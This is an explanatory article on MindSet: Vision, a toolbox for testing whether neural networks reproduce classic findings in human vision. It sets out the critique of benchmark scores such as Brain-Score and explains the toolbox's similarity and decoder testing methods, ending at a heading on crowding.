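# MindSet: Vision, Jeffrey Bowers's toolbox for testing neural networks on psychology experiments

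## Jeffrey Bowers's group and the origin of the toolbox

MindSet: Vision is a free collection of 30 image datasets, with code, for testing whether artificial neural networks respond as people do in classic experiments on human vision. The images are like those psychologists have long shown to volunteers, including size illusions, half-hidden shapes, dot patterns and line drawings of everyday objects. Valerio Biscione, Jeffrey Bowers and ten colleagues released the collection in April 2024, and a revised version of the accompanying paper followed in March 2026.

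The project came out of a dispute about the evidence for neural networks as models of human vision. Many vision scientists consider them the best current models of human object recognition, and base much of that claim on scores for how well the networks predict human behaviour and brain recordings. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that such scores can support the claim.

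### Deep neural networks as models of vision

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program made of many layers of simple units. An image enters it as a grid of numbers, about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the default size in MindSet. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by connection strengths, or weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next. In a network that names objects, the last layer has one unit for each category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit is most active.

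The program sets its own weights during training. It works through a large set of labelled photographs, compares its answer with each label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The usual set is ImageNet, whose best-known version has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. ImageNet was also used in an annual contest that ended in 2017. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues report in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that by then 29 of the 38 competing teams had passed 95 percent accuracy, which matched or beat human performance on the same pictures. The contest gave each program five guesses per photograph. The models that psychologists had built could not identify objects in photographs.

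The case for DNNs as models of the brain also rests on their predictions, since success at a task is not enough to make a program a brain model. DNNs predict better than other models which objects people will misidentify and how neurons, or regions of the brain in a scanner, will respond to a given picture. On this basis, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that DNNs "provide the current best models of visual information processing in the primate brain". Bowers and colleagues collected several such statements. They noted that the same researchers admit the models are far from perfect, but Bowers's group thinks the resemblances get all the attention.

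### How Brain-Score turns predictions into a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of data with a rule for scoring models on it. This dispute centres on Brain-Score, a benchmark that a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2018. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how similar any network is to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects. They also opened a website where researchers could submit a network and see its rank.

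Vision researchers had worked piecemeal, with one laboratory modelling a single brain area and another a single kind of judgement. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) compared this to people who each grasp one part of an elephant. They wanted every model to be tested against all the relevant data under the same conditions. A model had to take in the same images as the eye and attempt the same tasks as the human or animal subjects, and its makers had to commit to which of its internal parts matched which brain regions. They argued that, besides published data, this required written steps for repeating each experiment on a network and a measure for comparing the results.

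The neural half of the 2018 version used recordings from two macaque monkeys. The monkeys looked at 2,560 greyscale pictures, each with an object such as a car, a face or a fruit pasted on a background at a random size, position and angle. Electrodes recorded 88 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects, and 168 in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage.

No unit in a network corresponds in advance to any of these neurons, so the scoring procedure has to construct the match. Schrimpf and colleagues ran the same pictures through the network, took the activations, and looked for a weighted sum of them that would reproduce a neuron's responses:

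y = Xw + ε

Here y is the neuron's responses to the pictures, X is the network's activations, w is the weights of the sum and ε is noise in the recording. They fitted w on some of the pictures and used it to predict the neuron's responses to the rest. The neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and measured responses. The score for an area is the median over all its neurons, averaged over several ways of dividing up the pictures.

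Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict that variation. Brain-Score's software therefore sets a ceiling based on how consistent the recordings are. A sample output on its code page has a raw value of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. The final score is the raw value divided by the ceiling, then squared, and is roughly the share of the predictable variation that the model captures.

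The behavioural test in the 2018 version used data from 1,472 people who took part online. They saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had contained. To test a network on the same task, Schrimpf and colleagues trained a small readout that converts its activations into probabilities. If the picture shows a dog and the wrong option is a bear, the network's result for that picture is p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear)). Some pairs of objects are harder to tell apart than others whatever the picture, so they subtracted the average for each pair and correlated what was left with the human pattern over 240 pictures. A network scores higher if it has difficulty with the same pictures as people do, so one that never made a mistake would fall short of a perfect score.

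Error consistency, which Ahlert, Klein and colleagues describe in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), works on a similar principle. It measures the extent to which people and machines make mistakes on the same images. It has to correct for chance agreement, because two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time will agree, both right or both wrong, on 82 percent of images even if their mistakes are independent.

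In 2018, the overall Brain-Score was the average of the V4, IT and behavioural scores. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 scored highest. Networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to have higher Brain-Scores, but the link was weaker among those that classified at least 70 percent of ImageNet images correctly on the first guess. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that modellers would need more guidance from neuroscience. Ahlert and colleagues explain that by 2024 the platform also covered V1 and V2, the first stages of visual processing in the cortex, and the overall score was the average of one neural and one behavioural score.

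When Bowers and his co-authors examined the Brain-Score site, it listed 18 behavioural benchmarks, 17 of them from a single study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. That study had deliberately varied its images, for example by showing the same kinds of object as photographs and as line drawings, to find out how much shape matters. Brain-Score averaged over all 17 conditions, which hid the effect of any one change to the images.

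In the 2018 paper, Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that the network that best emulates the brain becomes "the current best understanding of how the brain actually works". York University in Toronto described artificial networks in much the same way in *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), calling them the current best understanding of the brain's visual system, even as it announced a study that found a possible flaw in these models.

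### Bowers and his collaborators

Bowers came to this debate from experimental psychology, where his earlier projects dealt with speech perception and spoken word production. From 2017 to 2022 he led Generalisation in Mind and Machine, a project funded by the European Research Council that compared how people and neural networks handle cases unlike those they have learned from. On his University of Bristol profile page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, he complains that researchers in the field often "draw causal conclusions from correlational studies".

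Many of MindSet's developers had earlier worked with Bowers on narrower versions of the same question. Biscione, the toolbox's first author, showed with Bowers in 2021 that a common type of network does not automatically recognise an object that has moved to a new position, though it can learn to. The two then tested networks on Gestalt effects, in which the arrangement of parts changes what a person sees. They found some sensitivity, but only in late layers, whereas in people these effects seem to arise early. Marin Dujmović led work on the pitfalls of a popular technique for comparing networks with brains, and Gaurav Malhotra led a study that concluded that human-like representations of shape do not simply emerge from learning to classify objects. John Hummel, of the University of Illinois, belongs to an older modelling tradition. In 1992 he and Irving Biederman published a shape-recognition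 network designed to bind an object's parts together with the relations between them.

The group has also reported successes with neural networks. Benjamin Evans, of the University of Sussex, reported with Malhotra and Bowers that building filters modelled on biology into a network made it more robust to noise. The title of a recent article by Bowers describes networks trained on words as giving a "surprisingly good account" of visual form priming, in which briefly seeing one letter string speeds the reading of a similar one.

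The collaborators brought their criticisms together in *Deep problems*, published online in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on 1 December 2022 and in the journal's 2023 volume. Bowers and colleagues claim that networks that predict behavioural and brain datasets well may share little with biological vision, and that those same networks account for almost no findings from psychological research.

The group makes this claim about predictions because photographs contain many cues at once, so a network that relies on texture might still predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. The group therefore proposes controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature of an image and measure the effect. They want these experiments to be severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of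 cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that severe testing matters all the more for deep learning models because they are so opaque.

The group acknowledged within a year that part of the explanation for "almost no findings" was that most researchers had never tried to account for psychological findings with their networks. It added that when someone did try, the networks generally failed, and that reported successes often did not hold up under harder tests. In 2022 nobody could say how much of the gap reflected failed attempts and how much reflected a lack of attempts. The journal ran 29 commentaries on the article, many of them critical, but the quickest way to narrow that uncertainty was to make the experiments easy to run.

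### From benchmark to toolbox

The first public account of MindSet is a short paper for the Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, held in Oxford in August 2023. In *Introducing the MindSet benchmark for comparing DNNs to human vision*, Biscione, Yin and colleagues (2023) promised stimuli, an explanation of why each finding matters to theories of vision, and a worked example of how to test a network on it. About half the datasets existed then. Their examples used ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network already trained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen. They reported two results on illusions that fool people, and neither illusion fooled the network. They stressed that their aim was to get other researchers to test other networks, not to assess ResNet-152.

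The term "benchmark" did not suit the project's purpose well. In the same paper, Biscione and colleagues hoped to draw researchers away from competing for "an overall top score", which is what people generally use benchmarks for. The April 2024 preprint, *MindSet* (Biscione, Yin and colleagues, 2024), has "toolbox" in its subtitle and does not rank models. Its 30 datasets omit the tests of contrast sensitivity and of objects with inverted colours that were planned in 2023. The additions include the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object with others close around it. ResNet-152 was still the only network with worked results, apart from a few informal trials with GPT-4.

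The preprint also tackles the question of why modellers had left so much of psychology alone. Biscione and colleagues give four reasons:

- Many computer scientists and computational neuroscientists do not know the experiments, and those who do rarely find the data in a format they are used to.
- It is often unclear how one would test a network against a psychological finding, so improving a score on an existing benchmark is the easier job.
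- Some researchers distrust psychology because of its replication crisis, the discovery that many published results did not recur when other laboratories repeated the studies.
- Researchers are biased towards similarities between networks and people, and a severe test might not produce any.

The list is a diagnosis by one party to the dispute and isn't based on a survey of modellers. Its practical half is still hard to dispute, because Brain-Score's makers said much the same in 2020. They said that modellers who want to use someone else's experiment have trouble finding the data, and more trouble applying them properly "without knowing the experiment by heart". A toolbox can help with that by supplying images and scripts. It can also reduce distrust of psychology somewhat by sticking to effects that many laboratories have reproduced, as the MindSet team says it did. But it can't make modellers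 who prefer good news run tests their model might fail, or publish the results.

By the March 2026 revision, the team had gone well beyond a single example, testing 15 networks from six design families on nine of the 30 experiments, with mixed results. All but two of the networks already had high Brain-Scores, so it was difficult to blame the failures on a poor choice of models. The toolbox paper still appears to be a preprint. The 2023 conference paper was peer-reviewed, but it describes a half-built collection.

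In the revised paper, the team is milder about DNNs than the title *Deep problems* might suggest. It does not think that DNNs' current failures on psychological experiments make them unimportant for understanding human vision, and it has "no doubt" that researchers can build DNNs that succeed on many of the tasks. The team now says the toolbox is meant to identify where current networks fall short, so that researchers can develop better models of human vision.

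## The case against ranking models by benchmark scores

The Bowers group argues against relying on prediction scores, beginning with the kind of data behind most of them. It concludes by refusing to give MindSet a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score.

### Observational data and confounds

Biscione and colleagues argue that almost all benchmarks comparing networks with human vision use observational data rather than data from controlled experiments. Observational data here are responses to images that nobody altered to test a hypothesis. A person or a monkey does the same task with many pictures of some general kind, such as objects in natural scenes.

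One objection is that Brain-Score already contains many altered images, from the pasted objects shown to the monkeys to Geirhos's line drawings. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, reply that the problem is the analysis. Brain-Score pools the monkeys' data much as it pools Geirhos's, so the score doesn't reflect the effect of changing a pose or a background. That complaint is fair, but it is about how researchers use the data, and they could fix some of the problem without making new recordings.

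Pooling does more harm because the features of objects in photographs don't vary independently. Almost everything shaped like a cat is covered in fur. For a researcher testing whether a network uses shape, fur is a confound, because it varies with shape and could explain the result instead. This matters because people identify objects mainly by shape, while most networks rely on texture.

A made-up example shows how far a confound can carry a prediction. Take a neuron in a visual system that goes by shape. It responds at +1 to a cat's outline and −1 to an elephant's. A network has a unit that registers only surface texture, with an activation of +1 for fur and −1 for wrinkled grey skin. Half of the photographs show cats and half show elephants. If the texture is always the usual one, the unit predicts the neuron perfectly. If bad lighting makes the texture misleading in 5 percent of the pictures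 of each animal, the correlation between unit and neuron is

r = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

Squaring the correlation of 0.9 gives 0.81, so a unit that doesn't respond to shape accounts for 81 percent of the variation in a neuron that responds only to shape. Testing on pictures left out of the fitting, as Brain-Score does, doesn't solve this problem, because cat shapes and fur occur together in those pictures too.

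An experimenter can separate shape from texture by making pictures of cats with elephant skin and elephants with cat fur. For these pictures, the neuron's response and the unit's activation have opposite signs. In a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of shape and texture, the correlation between the response and the activation drops to zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a popular way to compare networks with brains without fitting any weights, has the same weakness. For every pair of pictures, the researcher measures how different the two patterns of activation are in the network, does the same for the brain, and then correlates the two lists of distances. In the example, two cats are close together and a cat and an elephant are far apart in both systems, so the texture network would score well. Dujmović studied the pitfalls of RSA, and Biscione and colleagues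 cite that work to support their argument. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, the response by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues to the commentaries on *Deep problems*, adds a finding from two of the commentators, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, that RSA scores fell sharply when experimenters manipulated the images for theoretical reasons.

### Swapping the backgrounds in Brain-Score

Confounds could in principle produce good predictions, and Malhotra and Bowers looked in Brain-Score for evidence of whether they do in practice. They used one of its four sets of recordings from IT, the late visual area. The set covers 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories, and some of them show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds.

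Malhotra and Bowers used Brain-Score's own code to fit the networks' activations to the IT responses, and held out 168 pairs of pictures for the test. They gave each network either the picture the monkey had seen or one of the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background. If the predictions depended on the object, changing the background should have made little difference, but it reduced their accuracy by more than half for the four networks tested.

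The 2026 toolbox paper puts this more strongly than the original. Biscione and colleagues write that backgrounds "largely" drive Brain-Score's predictions for both IT and the earlier area V4. In the 2024 abstract, the claim covers only IT, and backgrounds account for "a good proportion" of the score.

The drop in score could also have come from the neurons' own sensitivity to backgrounds. The experimenters chose the backgrounds at random, so a background gave no clue to which object was in front of it and could help predict a neuron's response to a new picture only if the neuron itself was sensitive to the background. In that case, even a perfect model of the neuron would do worse after the swap, because its input would be a different scene from the one the monkey saw. Malhotra and Bowers have good grounds to say that the score doesn't measure object recognition alone. To show that the networks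 use backgrounds more than IT does, they would need to compare the drop with the change in the neurons' own responses when the same object appears on a new background. The recordings seem to allow that comparison, but the abstract doesn't include it.

### Equal predictions, unequal control

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group based largely at Harvard's Kempner Institute, provide better evidence in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. In recent surveys, hundreds of models had predicted responses in high-level visual cortex about equally well, and the group wanted to know whether they were equally good models. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which makes a network robust to tiny image changes designed to fool it. They recorded from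 face-selective patches of inferotemporal (IT) cortex in two macaques and used the responses to 800 photographs to fit a readout from each network to each recording site. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, changing them in whatever way the readout predicted would raise or lower the neuron's firing, and showed the results to the monkey the next day. If a readout has captured what drives a neuron, the firing should rise and fall as planned. For the robust network, the correlation averaged 0.855 over the five most reliable sites, against 0.470 for the standard network. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers thought the robust network's pictures emphasised the contours of whole faces, while the standard network's emphasised local texture, such as hair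 and fur.

This resembles the made-up cat and elephant example, in which two models score the same on photographs but one relies on outlines and the other on surfaces. The first study was small, but the pattern held when the team extended it. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks on five macaques, with recordings from V3 and V4 as well as IT. All but AlexNet, an older network, predicted responses to photographs about equally well, yet their synthetic pictures differed substantially, and the adversarially trained networks controlled the neurons most consistently. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), published in October, also reports that leading models with similar predictions differed in how well they controlled neurons. A study of human brain regions, *Targeted perturbations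 reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), found brain-like responses to small image changes in robust networks but not in standard ones.

Ordinary images can hide real differences between models, as Bowers's group says. But the group's further claim, that only a controlled experiment can separate the cues, is somewhat too strong. Prince and colleagues revealed the difference by changing the images, but they didn't choose shape or texture in advance as the thing to vary. They used the networks' own readouts to determine the changes and described the contrast afterwards. This is another way to break a confound, besides a classic psychology experiment.

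The team's later theory complicates matters further. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace failures of control to the readout, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum wᵀx of the network's features x. Control, by contrast, means changing the picture along the weights w themselves. If the fitted weights are wrong by an amount δ, the average squared error that this adds on natural images is

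δᵀΣδ

where Σ records how much the features vary, and vary together, across those images. Fine detail varies little. In a direction where the variance is 0.01, a weight error of 1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so the fitting procedure has little reason to correct it. When researchers use the same weights to make a picture, the whole error goes into the image, as fine-grained patterns that barely affect the real neuron.

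On this account, a network can fail at control even though it contains the right features. Wang and colleagues point out that some networks whose own pictures failed to drive neurons could still predict which of the other networks' pictures would. This does little to defend Brain-Score, which also relies on fitted weighted sums, but it makes it harder to conclude that a network with poor control responds only to texture.

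Other researchers hope to make prediction scores more informative. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) is motivated by the same concern, that models with similar scores may capture different aspects of the neurons' responses. It breaks the scores down by type of image and by how few of a model's units are enough to make the prediction. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) introduces a new way of mapping models onto brains and presents it as proof that high predictivity need not conflict with an accurate account of mechanism. Methods like these could expose a poor match that a flexible readout hides, but they can't separate shape from texture if every cat in the test images is furry, because a texture unit would then match a shape neuron under any mapping.

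### Severe tests

Bowers's group takes its idea of a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) also gives a minimum requirement, under which data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. Testing whether a network predicts responses to ordinary photographs doesn't meet even this minimum for the claim that the network recognises objects by shape, because a network that relies on texture would also pass.

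Mayo describes an experiment that tests models better than benchmark scores do. People and networks both learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, without being told the rule. The experimenter then rearranges the parts, for instance by moving the upper part below the other. People now put the object in a different category, but the networks don't.

In a comment under Mayo's post, Bowers gives an example from outside vision. Centaur, a model of human cognition published in *Nature*, predicted held-out data better than cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. *Nature* rejected their critique, and Bowers quotes the editor as saying that nobody should expect the model "to replicate in extreme situations".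 This is a weak defence here, because limited capacity is one of the best-known facts about human short-term memory. The editor does have a point in general, since every model breaks down somewhere and a failure only counts against claims that cover the case.

Bowers believes that journals and conferences discourage this kind of work. He reports that two leading machine-learning conferences rejected the MindSet paper, NeurIPS twice and ICLR once. One reviewer complained that the results didn't show how to improve the models. He sees a little progress in a recent Brain-Score competition, which asked researchers to build tests that make models fail.

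### Why MindSet has no leaderboard and no human data

In the 2024 version of the paper, Biscione and colleagues decline to make a leaderboard because each of their experiments tests a different hypothesis, so averaging the results makes little sense. Suppose one network is subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion but can't recognise dotted line drawings, and another recognises the drawings but isn't subject to the illusion. Their average scores could be identical, and a researcher who saw only those averages wouldn't know what to repair in either network.

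Brain-Score has combined different measures into one score for years. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes the overall score at that time as the mean of a behavioural score, one score each for V4 and IT, and a score for the timing of responses in IT. Ahlert and colleagues, who compared up to 241 models on 50 measures, note that two sound measures that disagree strongly must capture different things and would rank the models differently, so the choice of measures matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* lists poor discrimination between models and a lack of robustness among the known problems with brain-alignment rankings.

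An average can still be useful to someone who needs a single model for many purposes and accepts how the average weights the individual scores. The Kempner results also rank models by how well they control neurons, and that ranking is informative because it concerns one clearly defined ability. The group's objection is strongest against totals that combine results bearing on different hypotheses, and much weaker against comparing models on a single experiment. The 2026 revision drops the passage on ranking from its main text but still contrasts the toolbox with the usual practice of measuring how much overall variance a model explains.

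MindSet also lacks the human responses to each experiment's images that most benchmarks include. In the 2026 version, Biscione and colleagues concede that such data "would be a useful addition" but give three reasons for leaving them out. The direction of each effect is well known and robust, so researchers can already check whether a network shows it. A single dataset per experiment would be an unreliable standard, given psychology's replication problems. They also fear that researchers would compete to fit that dataset instead of designing new experiments on the same phenomenon.

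The fear is reasonable, given what happened with Brain-Score, but leaving out human data limits what the toolbox can show. Without human results on the same images, a researcher can tell whether a network shows an illusion in the right direction, but not whether the illusion is as strong as in people or changes in strength with the same changes to the figure. Two networks could both pass even if one showed a barely detectable effect and the other an effect several times too large. Bowers's team treats size as relevant, since it describes some networks' errors on one illusion as unlike a human's in magnitude, but it can judge this by eye only because those errors are enormous. For subtler cases, someone will have to collect the human data, ideally from several versions of each experiment so that no single set becomes the target.

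### The commentaries and Bowers's response

James DiCarlo, one of Brain-Score's creators, and six co-authors defended the benchmark approach in their commentary on *Deep problems*. They argued that a scientific understanding of human vision requires models that can take any image as input and a common scheme for evaluating them. They saw no way forward except an "open, transparent and community-driven" comparison of models. They also complained that Bowers and his co-authors criticised neural networks without offering anything better. The argument for a common scheme has force, because if every laboratory picks its own tests, each can favour the phenomena its model explains, and nobody finds out whether a model that handles one illusion can also recognise objects.

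Tal Golan and 14 co-authors argued instead that deep neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about computation. On this view, one network's failure counts against that network but doesn't discredit the language. Golan and colleagues also saw risks in both controlled experiments and studies with many natural images. Controlled experiments inherit the biases of the theories behind them and may miss how difficult it is to see in realistic conditions. Studies with many natural images can test a model more broadly but may not settle which mechanism is at work. They wanted models that account for data across the whole range, from controlled experiments to natural images.

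Bowers and colleagues replied that DiCarlo's team had not addressed confounds. They did not object to open comparison, and pointed to MindSet, then under construction, as an example of it. They listed several older models as better ones, including Hummel and Biederman's shape-recognition network, which captures people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. Those models work on simple drawings and can't process photographs, so Brain-Score would give them low scores or couldn't test them. To Bowers and colleagues, recognising photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry". This view of what explanation requires is defensible, but it doesn't answer the worry about narrow models. When other commentators pointed out that a model of crowding usually can't explain how the visual system fills in missing parts of an image, Bowers's group answered that current deep networks explain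 neither.

In reply to Golan and colleagues, Bowers and colleagues said they were disputing the claim that particular networks resemble human vision, and that nobody had claimed that one network's failure refutes them all. They also rejected the idea of a middle ground, arguing that an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or it doesn't. Golan's team had cited two discoveries that led to better networks, the bias towards texture and the vulnerability to adversarial images. Bowers and colleagues answered that both came from controlled experiments.

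DiCarlo's team announced that Brain-Score would add a controlled study by Baker and Elder on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and said that some networks matched the human data as closely as the noise in those data allowed. Bowers's group welcomed the addition but noted that all four networks had failed in Baker and Elder's tests. It also asked that Brain-Score judge models by how well they explain the effect of the manipulation, rather than fold the result into overall accuracy. DiCarlo's claim about noise requires human data for the same images, which MindSet doesn't supply.

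Since then, some of the defenders have also run interventions. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), a study from DiCarlo's laboratory, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested in macaques whether altering natural images could change the activity of chosen IT neurons without affecting their neighbours. Golan and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who both signed the second commentary, had introduced "controversial stimuli", images about which two models make conflicting predictions, in 2020. Prince and colleagues used the same idea to check their result, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Kriegeskorte was still promoting disagreement between models as a research method in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*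 (2026). Talia Konkle, who signed Golan's commentary replying to Bowers, was also the last-named author of the Kempner work, which provides some of the best evidence for his complaint about prediction scores.

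## How a psychology experiment becomes a test for a network

Psychologists measure what people do, such as how fast they find a target, which of two lines they call longer, or how often they name a drawing correctly. A network that classifies images can only name the object. It doesn't take longer over a difficult picture, and it can't report that a circle looks large. To repeat an experiment on it, a researcher needs a rule, which modellers call a linking hypothesis, that connects something measurable in the network with the human result. For each experiment, MindSet supplies the pictures, a suggested way to make the link, and the result that would count as human-like.

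### What the datasets contain

Biscione and colleagues sort the datasets into three groups. The first covers low- and mid-level vision, in which the visual system picks out edges and contrasts and assembles them into surfaces and parts. One of the simplest datasets shows white lines of varying length and brightness to test Weber's law, which states that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting value. For example, people easily tell a 1 cm line from a 2 cm line but have trouble telling 100 cm from 101 cm.

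Other sets in this group deal with shape. A straight edge looks straight from almost any viewpoint, whereas the apparent bend of a curved edge changes as the viewer moves. People notice more readily when a curved part becomes straight than when it becomes more curved, and MindSet includes simple solids and line figures altered in both ways. Another set recreates drawings from a 1996 study by John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz. In one version of each figure, a part moves from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse, while in the other both parts move together, keeping their relation the same. People mistake the second version for the original far more often than they do the first.

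The second group consists of illusions of size, orientation and lightness. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length lie across a pair of lines that converge toward the top, and the upper horizontal line looks longer. The usual explanation is that the visual system takes the upper line to be farther away. In the Thatcher effect, the eyes and mouth of a face are turned upside down, which looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is specific to faces, so MindSet also includes words with some letters rotated. Some of the illusions have no accepted explanation, but Biscione and colleagues argue that a model of human vision should show them anyway. That seems right, since people see the illusions whatever the cause.

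The third group, shape and object recognition, contains everyday objects drawn as line drawings, silhouettes and stranger variants. It also includes a simple reasoning task in which the network must judge whether two shapes are the same. The shapes come in ten styles, and the suggested method is to train a network on some styles and test it on the others.

MindSet's scripts cover three testing methods. Most sets in the first group call for similarity judgement analysis, most illusions for the decoder method, and most of the object pictures for out-of-distribution classification.

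### Similarity judgement analysis

This method compares the activations that two images produce. It suits experiments on visual search, because people take longer to find a target when it resembles the objects around it. If people search slowly for one picture among copies of another, a human-like network should produce similar activations for the two.

One of these experiments concerns amodal completion. When a cup stands in front of a plate, people perceive a whole, partly hidden plate rather than a plate with a piece missing. In 1998 Ronald Rensink and James Enns asked people to find a notched square among whole ones. People found it easily when the notch was plainly visible, but much more slowly when a circle touched the square at the notch, so that the square seemed to continue behind it. The visible part of the square was the same in both cases, which suggests that the visual system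 fills in the hidden corner early and automatically.

MindSet turns this into three kinds of picture. The unoccluded picture has a whole square and a separate circle. In the occluded picture the circle appears to cover part of the square. The notched picture has a square with that part cut out and no circle over the gap. Squares and circles also swap roles. The researcher feeds the pictures to the network one at a time, records the activations at each layer, and compares them in pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

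cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of activations for the two pictures. The product a · b is the sum of each activation in the first list times its counterpart in the second. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared activations in a. The result is 1 if the two patterns have the same proportions, even if one is stronger overall, and 0 if they have no active units in common.

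An invented layer of two units might have activations of (3, 1) for the unoccluded picture, (3, 2) for the occluded one and (1, 3) for the notched one. The similarity of unoccluded to occluded is then 11 / (√10 × √13), or about 0.96, and the similarity of unoccluded to notched is 6 / 10, or 0.60. This layer passes the test, because a human-like network should represent the occluded square as closer to the whole square than the notched one is. A network that registered only the visible parts would not be expected to do this, since the occluded and notched squares are missing the same piece.

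In people, amodal completion happens early in visual processing, perhaps as early as V1, so the layer at which a network shows it also matters. But nobody knows exactly which layer of a network corresponds to which stage of the brain, and a researcher who searches dozens of layers could find the desired result in one of them by chance.

The dot patterns for emergent features, a Gestalt effect, use the same measure in a neater design. James Pomerantz and colleagues showed people four panels with one dot each and asked them to find the panel whose dot was in a different place. They then added a second dot, in the same position in all four panels. The second dot carried no information about which panel was different, yet people found that panel faster. Together, the two dots formed a new feature, such as a slant in one panel when the pairs in the others were level.

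MindSet uses pairs of pictures instead of four panels. Each pair starts with one dot per picture, in different places, and a script then adds an identical dot to both. The added dot makes the pictures easier for people to tell apart, so in a human-like network it should reduce the similarity between the activations for the two pictures. In a network with one unit for each dot position and no sensitivity to arrangement, the similarity would rise instead. The activations for the first pair would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a similarity of 0, and the shared dot would change them to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. A further dot, either in line with the others or not, tests sensitivity to straight lines. The effect should be largest for the distance between dots, smaller for whether they form a line and smallest for their slant.

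Similarity analysis also works with pictures that a network has no name for. In their 2024 example, Biscione and colleagues showed ResNet-152 unfamiliar blobs filled with various textures. They measured the straight-line distance between activations, which the scripts offer as an alternative to cosine similarity. People match such blobs by shape, so if the network does too, its activations for two textured versions of one blob should be closer together than those for two different blobs. ResNet-152 showed this pattern weakly in its early layers, less in later ones and not at all in its output. In people, judgements of this kind draw on representations of shape that form after the early stages of visual processing.

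### The decoder method

Similarity analysis compares whole pictures, so it is a poor way to find out how a network represents one part of a picture, such as the central circle in the Ebbinghaus illusion. People see that circle as larger when small circles surround it and as smaller when large ones do. To test a network for the same bias, the researcher has to extract an estimate of the circle's size from the network.

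The decoder method attaches a small readout, often a single layer of weights, to one layer of the network. Only the readout is trained, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The readout learns to estimate the size of a red circle in the centre of a picture, with white circles of random sizes scattered across the image, an arrangement that creates no illusion in people. The researcher then tests the readout on the illusion itself, with the white circles arranged around the red one. The illusion is kept out of the training pictures because the readout could learn to correct for the surrounding circles.

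The 2026 version of the toolbox paper expresses the result as a percentage error:

error = 100 × (estimated size − true size) / true size

In an example with invented numbers, the red circle is 40 pixels across. The readout estimates 42 pixels (+5 percent) when the surrounding circles are small and 38 pixels (−5 percent) when they are large. These errors are in the same directions as people's.

Suppose instead that the estimates are 48 and 46 pixels, with errors of +20 and +15 percent. The estimates still differ in the same direction as people's, but both are too high, whereas Biscione and colleagues expect an underestimate with large circles. The overall bias might come from the readout, which was not trained on this arrangement of circles. The difference between conditions is therefore better evidence than either error alone, provided the errors are small enough to show that the readout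 can still measure size.

In the 2024 paper, Biscione and colleagues attached five readouts at different depths of ResNet-152 and found no Ebbinghaus illusion. The errors did not differ significantly between arrangements of the circles.

To test a network on a lightness illusion, a researcher needs its estimate of the grey value at a single point. Each training picture therefore contains 20 overlapping grey shapes and a small white arrow pointing at one pixel. The readout learns to output that pixel's grey value, from 0 to 255. A researcher can then add the arrow to any picture. In the 2023 conference paper, Biscione and colleagues used this method to test ResNet-152 on Adelson's checker shadow, in which two squares of a checkerboard are the same grey but the one in shadow looks lighter. They moved the arrow across the critical squares, and the readouts gave similar values for all of them,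 so the network didn't reproduce the illusion. The only other illusion in the paper that it didn't reproduce was the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks larger.

### Crowding and uncrowding

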